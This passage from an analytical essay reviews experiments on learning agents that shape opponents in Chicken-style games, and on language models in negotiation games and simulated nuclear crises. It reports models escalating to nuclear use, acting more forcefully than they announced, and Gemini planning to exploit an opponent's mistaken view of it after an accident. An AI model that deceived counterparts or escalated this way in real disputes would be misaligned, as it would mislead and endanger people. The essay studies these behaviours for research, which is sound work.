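A simple responder learns to accept unfair offers because $2 is better than nothing. But if the responder accepts unfair offers less than 5/8 of the time, the proposer earns more from fair ones. A LOLA responder can take this into account. With a look-ahead rate of 1, it learned to refuse more often over part of the range of possible policies, giving up $2 now so that the proposer would learn to offer $5.

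An SOS responder does not learn this. It has only one parameter to adjust, and both its immediate payoff and its forecast of the proposer's next step push that parameter towards accepting. SOS does not let shaping reverse that direction, so the feature meant to prevent arrogance also stops the responder from learning a useful threat.

The LOLA responder is closer to Schelling's account than the agent that always drives straight, because it responds to the proposer's incentives and only has to refuse some of the time. Yudkowsky's policy also gives the 5/8 threshold for an opponent that demands $8 out of $10. Unlike in Schelling's account, though, the responder controls the risk, because it decides how often to refuse.

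The responder's threat is also easier to use than one in Chicken. The proposer has no similar threat, so the two agents cannot both wait for the other to give in. But Willi and colleagues later found that LOLA did not consistently reach the fair split, even at a high look-ahead rate. Only COLA, their own method, did so. At low rates, every method they tested ended with the unfair split.

### When two shapers meet

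An agent that shapes its opponent's learning usually gets a higher payoff if the opponent does not do the same. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one language model to shape another in repeated Chicken. The shaper updated only after its opponent had learned from five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. Early in training, the shaper began to swerve much less often. By the end, it averaged a payoff of 2.98 out of a possible 3, while its opponent averaged 1.01.

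The shaper adjusted somewhat to its opponent, and was quicker to stop swerving against opponents that were initially more likely to swerve. But the main experiments paired it only with simple learners, which nearly always swerved, so the experiments could not show whether it would swerve against an opponent that kept going straight.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, did pair shapers with each other. They used Clifton's payoffs with a crash that cost 100 instead of 10, and also tested a new method, M-FOS. It treats each whole episode as one move in a longer game and learns by trial and error how to influence an opponent over 100 updates. It does not need to know how the opponent learns. Each row shows the average payoff to the method named at the left:

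| | Against M-FOS | Against a simple learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | −0.01 | 0.97 | −0.94 |
| **Simple learner** | −1.03 | 0.00 | −0.97 |
| **LOLA** | 0.87 | 0.94 | −85.96 |

Against most random opponents, LOLA drove straight with high probability after a single update. This worked against both other methods, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged a payoff of −85.96. The two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, so the pair must have crashed about 86% of the time. The penalty for a crash is so large that a win justifies at most about a 2% risk of one.

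M-FOS lost to LOLA because it had to start from a random policy, and LOLA was already driving straight by the time it could respond. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS learn its starting policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. As in the models of commitment before play, the agent that could be firm first did better. The two averages sum to −1, which implies a crash about 0.5% of the time. A small risk of crashing that makes a stubborn opponent yield looks more like brinkmanship than anything LOLA did, although these averages do not show whether M-FOS raised the risk deliberately.

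Willi and colleagues used the same payoffs to test COLA, which trains neural networks to find a pair of updates that are each right given the other. At high look-ahead rates, COLA agents both swerved, while SOS agents crashed. Their LOLA agents crashed only when they used the approximation. Lu and colleagues report −85.96 for LOLA but describe it with the exact formula, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The look-ahead rate or other details of the setup may explain the difference. The worked example above, in which the exact and first-order rules coincide, shows that exact calculation doesn't always prevent a crash.

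A revised version of *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a more recent test. The shaper was LOQA, which estimates how much its opponent has learned to value each action and then tries to change those values. *LOQA* (2024) explains the idea with the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent defects more often after its opponent defects, the opponent learns that defection brings less reward, so it cooperates more.

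Gallego and colleagues paired LOQA with agents that reasoned about it to different depths. If both agents swerved, each got 0. If only one did, it got −2 and the other got 1, and a crash gave each −4. The results were:

- **An agent that ignored its opponent**, and one that predicted LOQA's moves from their past frequency, both learned to swerve while LOQA drove straight.
- **A strategic reasoner**, which expected LOQA to adapt to its behaviour, also drove straight. Each waited for the other to concede, and they settled into crashing.
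- **An agent that considered several types of opponent** worked out that LOQA would never swerve and gave way. It got −2, the best payoff available against an opponent that always drives straight.

Against WoLF-PHC, an older learning algorithm that adapted to its opponent, the strategic reasoner got its preferred outcome, while the agent that relied on past frequencies had to yield. The strategic reasoner's approach led to disaster when the opponent didn't adapt.

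The payoffs in these experiments give very different limits on how much risk is worth running to win instead of yielding:

| Experiment | Yield alone | Win | Crash | Largest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues; Willi and colleagues | −1 | 1 | −100 | 2% |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 1 | 3 | −5 | 25% |
| Hutter | 0 | 40 | −30 | 57% |
| Gallego and colleagues | −2 | 1 | −4 | 60% |

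Agents that practised brinkmanship should have been far more cautious in Lu and colleagues' experiment than in Gallego and colleagues'. But LOLA agents crashed most of the time in Lu's experiment, and LOQA and the strategic reasoner kept crashing in Gallego's. Neither pair stopped near its limit, though the comparison is rough because the algorithms differ.

### Rediscovered commitment or bad predictions

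These results can be read as agents rediscovering commitment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) presents opponent shaping as a "spontaneous rediscovery" of strategies from game theory. The best evidence for this in Chicken is Hutter's winning SOS agent, which learned to ignore its opponent without being programmed to and profited from doing so. LOQA also profited by not swerving against agents that would adapt.

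These agents could still swerve, unlike a driver without a steering wheel, because a learning agent can change its policy at the next update. It keeps driving straight because its training continues to favour that, so an opponent can treat this as a commitment only if it expects the training to continue in the same way.

The agents may instead crash because they mispredict each other. Hutter favours this explanation for the first-order agents, and it fits the deadlock between LOQA and the strategic reasoner, each of which expected the other to concede. It also explains why the agents don't learn from repeated crashes. LOLA's update rule assumes that the opponent is a simple learner, and evidence doesn't change that assumption. The agent that escaped the deadlock with LOQA could revise its view of its opponent.

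Bad prediction cannot be the whole explanation, though. Willi and colleagues measured how far each method's updates were from being correct given the other agent's updates. In Chicken, at a look-ahead rate of 0.5, SOS crashed with an error score of 475. Two methods that swerved had higher scores, 2,330 for competitive gradient descent and 4,320 for a version of LOLA with several layers of mutual prediction. These scores are averages over many possible policies, so they may not reflect the errors that mattered during training. But Willi and colleagues' proof that arrogance can persist when predictions are correct does not depend on these scores.

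Commitment describes what a shaper does to an opponent that adapts, but misprediction better explains most crashes between two shapers. The same training method can produce both, so an agent's success against simple learners is poor evidence of how it would do against a similar agent.

If the agents are rediscovering commitment, Schelling's account applies mainly through his earlier point that a party can win by being visibly unable to retreat. He also remarks that threats often fail to control madmen and small children, and an agent that ignores its opponent has the same advantage. Visibility matters because the opponent has to notice the agent's firmness to yield to it. Most of these experiments provided that visibility by giving agents access to each other's policies or a record of past play, so the agents did not have to learn to signal. The gradual increase in risk that Schelling describes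 does not apply, because the winning agent moves to defying with certainty and continues to do so.

If the agents are mispredicting each other, they still share a risk that neither controls, since both can end up in a disaster that neither was aiming for. But they are not using that risk deliberately. Schelling's negotiator knows that the situation may get out of hand and relies on the other side knowing it too. A LOLA agent that predicts its opponent will swerve calculates that the danger is falling, even as its own update makes a crash more likely.

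## Whether language models' play in Chicken predicts how they handle a crisis

The learning agents in these experiments could play only the game they had trained on, so nobody could check whether the ones that drove straight would also bully an opponent in a more complex dispute. Language models make this check possible because the same model can play Chicken, haggle over a price and lead a fictional country through a crisis without retraining.

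If Chicken represents distributional conflict well, a language model that often holds firm in it should also demand larger shares, concede less and escalate further in other settings. A model that holds firm less often when the crash is worse should also become more careful as a crisis becomes more dangerous. If these predictions fail, researchers can still use Chicken to study how agents learn, but they have little reason to use it to predict a particular model's behavior in a serious dispute.

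### Chicken among 38 games

In the April 2026 study, Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, for a total of 578,425 rounds. The games included ordinary Chicken, a high-stakes version with a lower payoff for crashing, the Nash demand game, and alternating offers, in which two players take turns proposing how to split a shrinking pie. In the prompts, Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters and told the models how many rounds they would play.

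Affonso combines the two versions of Chicken into one index, the share of rounds in which a model takes the risky option. The index was below 9% for 20 of the 25 models, so by this measure most models are cautious and similar. Two models that each drove straight in 9% of rounds, independently of each other, would crash in fewer than 1% of rounds.

Because the index combines the two versions, we can't tell from it whether models swerved more often when the crash was worse. Any such effect would have been hard to detect anyway, since most models already swerved more than 90% of the time. Affonso gives no separate result for alternating offers. In the demand game, average demands covered the narrow range described earlier. Anthropic's models averaged between 32% and 41%, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more.

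Affonso doesn't report whether the models that held firm in Chicken also demanded more in the demand game. The nearest comparison is that models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and toughness in negotiation are separate traits. That makes sense if the prisoner's dilemma tests whether a model will keep a deal and the demand game tests how it divides the gains from one. But the demands varied so little that a real connection might not have shown up.

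The evidence is also thinnest for the strongest models. Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, played one another. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against simple programs, once per program in each game. A program that follows a fixed rule cannot be deterred by the risk of a crash, so these games are weak evidence about brinkmanship.

### A crisis with rungs, signals and accidents

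Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three models in a much richer setting. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. One state had the better nuclear weapons and the other had the larger army. A turn went as follows:

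1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next action.
2. Each model announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. It had 30 options, which ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.
3. The game revealed both actions at once. The side that had acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions.
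4. Any action at or above nuclear signalling, which means announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, had a 5% to 15% chance of causing an accident. An accident moved the action one to three rungs up the ladder, and only the side that suffered it knew that it was unintended.

A side won outright if it gained a large enough lead in territory. Otherwise, the side that was ahead at the end won.

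This design has several features of Schelling's account that a payoff table lacks. The models can raise the danger one rung at a time, see what the other side did last turn, and back down. They also can't fully control the result. If both sides stay at the nuclear level for three turns and each has a 10% chance of an accident per turn, there is a 47% chance of at least one accident. Each side's chance per turn depends on the model's own estimate of the risk of miscalculation, not on how high it has climbed. But an accident does far more damage near the top, where one to three rungs can separate a limited strike or a final warning from all-out nuclear war.

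### Threats that seldom worked

At least one side used nuclear signalling in every game, and both did in 95% of them. Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, also appeared in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

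Payne concludes that threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after actions at the nuclear level. After the actual use of nuclear weapons, they de-escalated 18% of the time according to one part of the paper and 14% according to another.

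By these numbers, threats usually failed, but they did not necessarily backfire. The other 73% of explicit threats include cases where the opponent carried on as before. To show that threats made matters worse, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

The models tried to use risk deliberately, which the agents trained on Chicken did not clearly do. At lower levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels, 60% to 70% of its actions were more forceful than announced. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of turns. After one accident, it reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to exploit this. This is close to Schelling's idea of profiting from a danger one does not fully control.

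Payne also argues that credibility sped up conflict. The evidence comes from the three games in which a model played itself:

| Players | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two copies of Claude treated each other's threats as credible and escalated quickly. The copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible but never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The copies of Gemini distrusted each other and immediately took a nuclear step. Three games can't separate the effect of credibility from the differences between the models.

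The effect of deadlines has better support. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum, and twelve had to end within 12 to 20 turns. These are the wins and losses against other models:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Most of the reversal came from GPT-5.2. On Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, its average action rose from 78 to 200 under a deadline, while the averages for Claude and Gemini hardly changed. All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in games with a deadline. If those wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, the chance of this would have been 3%.

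So luck is unlikely to explain the difference, but the scenarios plausibly could. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers, while those with a deadline included a feared nuclear first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, though he thinks the deadlines mattered most.

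Either way, the reversal is a problem for predicting behaviour in a crisis from a single score in Chicken. A prediction that GPT-5.2 would be passive would have been correct in only one half of the tournament.

### Rules that reward escalation

In Chicken, a crash is the worst outcome for both players. In Payne's game, a side that launched an all-out nuclear attack alone gained territory, just as a side did whenever it acted more forcefully than its opponent. The rules counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides launched in the same turn. Accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, and both times it destroyed Gemini and won the game.

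The game also had no deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Every game had a winner, and one side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so a concession mostly gave the opponent territory. This scoring is a simpler explanation for the lack of concessions than the ones Payne offers. Payne finds the lack puzzling and suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate, or that they see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring also makes the simulation a poor test of distributional conflict, because the two sides had no gain to share.

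The prompts also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, the models were told that whichever side hesitated faced annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. That was the scenario in which Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. In another scenario, whoever held more territory on the last turn would get an entire mining concession. One leader's profile described his unpredictable "bravado", and Gemini used the same word when it explained its strategy.

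Payne replies that each model played both states and that the three behaved very differently given the same prompts. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show that any of them would escalate as far with other prompts.

A forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises how Payne's 21 games handled accidents. The 46 accidents could only make an action more forceful, and Payne's charts count the results as the models' own behaviour. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened by accident, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other. The post suggests that Claude may have avoided all-out war partly through luck, because it often threatened to destroy cities, and an accident that moved its action up two rungs would have turned that threat into an attack.

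A model of brinkmanship can reasonably include only accidents that escalate the crisis, since the danger Schelling describes is slipping closer to war. The objection to counting these accidents as the language models' choices is stronger. It matters most for the claim that GPT-5.2 was willing to start an all-out nuclear war, because GPT-5.2 never chose to start one.

The models had also learned from a large amount of writing about nuclear strategy, probably including Schelling's. Payne counts their reasoning about commitment and credibility as support for Schelling's ideas. But a model that discusses commitment during a nuclear crisis may only be imitating the books and articles in its training data. Hutter's winning agent, by contrast, was not trained on any text, and learned to ignore its opponent because it did better that way. The source of the behaviour matters less for predicting what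 deployed systems will do, since they will have been trained on the same books.

Payne had no human players for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. An earlier US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues included human experts, and Payne cites its finding that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

### Later tests and newer models

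Several experiments from later in 2026 are relevant to Payne's findings, although none repeats his tournament. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion, and a prompt that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation. Newer models therefore remain sensitive to the kind of framing in Payne's scenarios.

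More realistic scenarios have produced less extreme results. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, argues that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay simulated specific conflicts, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times. Nuclear use usually occurred when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and it tended to stay limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining amid severe damage. Payne's rules encouraged escalation, but Keay's method may have encouraged restraint, because it required the model to weigh one against the other explicitly.

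For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend an action in 151 scenarios written by experts, with no opponent and no scoring. They collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's 95%, which is the share of games in which an event happened at least once. But they suggest that models advising on a single decision, with no territory to win, usually choose something milder.

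The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them was always the best move, and varied only the prompt's language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. No one could have predicted this difference from the payoffs, which were the same in both languages.

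Researchers still disagree about where the escalation comes from. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed states with AI players and argue that the cause is still unknown. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that a language model often also referees open-ended wargames, deciding what each action leads to, so the refereeing itself can cause escalation. Payne avoided this problem by resolving each turn with fixed rules. Matlin thinks that such games are useful for exposing failures, but that neither they nor ordinary benchmarks can show that a model is safe to rely on.

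### Do small games predict anything here?

The best evidence that language models' play in Chicken predicts how they handle a crisis comes from a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros had language models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and recorded nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini played ruthlessly, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they did much worse as a result, and Anthropic's Claude played flexibly. Payne sees striking parallels between these results and how models behaved in the crisis games, even though the earlier experiment used older models.

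But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two experiments would agree on the order one time in six by chance. And for GPT-5.2, the parallel holds only in the games without a deadline.

Affonso's results fit the pattern less well. In the ten games that tested cooperation, the four strongest Claude models cooperated most, about 70% of the time, yet Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended crises by escalating further than its opponents. The two findings involve different versions of Claude, so both may be right.

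Gemini 3 Flash took part in both studies. It cooperated 57% of the time in Affonso's cooperation games, more than most models, which gave little indication that it would deliberately start a nuclear war in Payne's crises. It cooperated only 0.3% of the time after its opponent had defected, which might have been a better indication, but such signs are easy to find after the fact. Its cooperation fell sharply in the last round of Affonso's games, whereas deadlines barely changed its average action in Payne's crises.

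Scores can also go out of date quickly. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. A strong link between how one model plays Chicken and how it behaves in a crisis might therefore not hold for its successor.

A model's answers to one question may not predict its answers to another, even when the two seem closely related. Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of their eight models on questions that were all about nuclear policy. Of the 28 pairs, 27 gave significantly different answers on escalation, but no pair did on whether a state should build nuclear weapons. Models that behaved alike on one subject often differed on another.

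In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of prompts. Its tendencies may still be stable, since a player in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken would also give different answers from run to run. Because of this variation, a useful test has to compare how often a model holds firm over many runs.

A direct test would have the same versions of many models play Chicken with several crash payoffs, then handle a crisis in which both sides could gain from a settlement and would lose from a disaster. If the models that held firm most often in Chicken also made the fewest concessions in the crisis, with and without a deadline, play in Chicken would have some predictive value.
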